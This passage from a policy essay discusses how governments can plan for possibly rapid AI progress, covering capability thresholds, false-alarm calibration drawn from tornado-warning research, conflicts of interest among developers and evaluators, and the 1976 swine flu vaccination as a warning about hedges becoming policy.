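The "then" can be weak too. According to Zinner, Anthropic's plans for its research threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and records of critical development work. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. That is understandable in a race like the one Tan models, but it means that reaching the threshold doesn't by itself slow AI development. A government can address this by requiring the same response from every large developer.

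The plan can also reverse the default when tests are unreliable. The rule could require a safeguard from a set date unless the developer shows that the dangerous capability is absent, rather than only once a test finds it. This suits cheap safeguards such as better monitoring. Whether to require an expensive one, such as a halt to training, should depend on the probability threshold, because reversing the default would impose the full cost whenever a test was inconclusive.

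### How the plan can go wrong

Even with a well-designed register, staff may start treating a planning weight as a forecast, as many climate researchers did with RCP8.5. To check for this, the ministry can ask staff each year to give their own probability for each scenario anonymously. If people who have spent the year on fast-AI exercises give 60%, while colleagues with the same briefings give 30%, the exercises have probably affected their beliefs. Officials should also search speeches and budget requests for scenarios quoted without their probabilities.

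False alarms can make people trust a warning system less, and the best evidence for this comes from weather forecasting. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people, other things being equal. In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt icy roads. More false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow advice, while adding the probability of frost improved their decisions. AI triggers will go off much less often than tornado warnings, so the size of the effect may differ, but publishing a probability with each alarm seems worthwhile.

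A low threshold makes false alarms normal. If a step is worth taking at a 20% chance of danger, four out of five alarms at exactly that level should turn out to be false. The ministry should say so before the first alarm, then record how each one turns out. Ten false alarms in a row at about 20% would be no surprise, since the chance of that is about 11% even if the estimates are right. For twenty in a row, the chance is about 1%, and the ministry should suspect its estimates.

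Agencies and companies may also promote the scenarios that suit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI central to its business while playing down the danger. A company can gain from telling investors that progress is fast and telling regulators that it is manageable, while a safety agency can gain budget if progress sounds alarmingly fast and hard to manage. Evaluators also have ties to companies. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for its work but relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them.

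Comparing what each organisation tells different audiences is a useful check. Securities filings are especially valuable because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic disclosed in such a filing that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The register should also name who supplied each estimate, state what they stand to gain, and include at least one estimate from someone with the opposite interest.

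Finally, a hedge can become the main plan. In 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. Stockpiling a vaccine would have been a sensible hedge, but American officials decided in a single step both to make one and to give it to the whole population. Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people before the government stopped the programme, following reports of a rare paralysing illness, and the epidemic never came. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg argued that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it.

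The plan should likewise separate drafting a licensing law from bringing it into force. If most of the AI budget goes to measures that are useful only if transformative AI arrives soon, and no trigger has yet occurred, the hedge has become the main policy. Before approving more spending, ministers should ask the officials in charge what evidence would persuade them to stop, and write the answer beside the expiry date.
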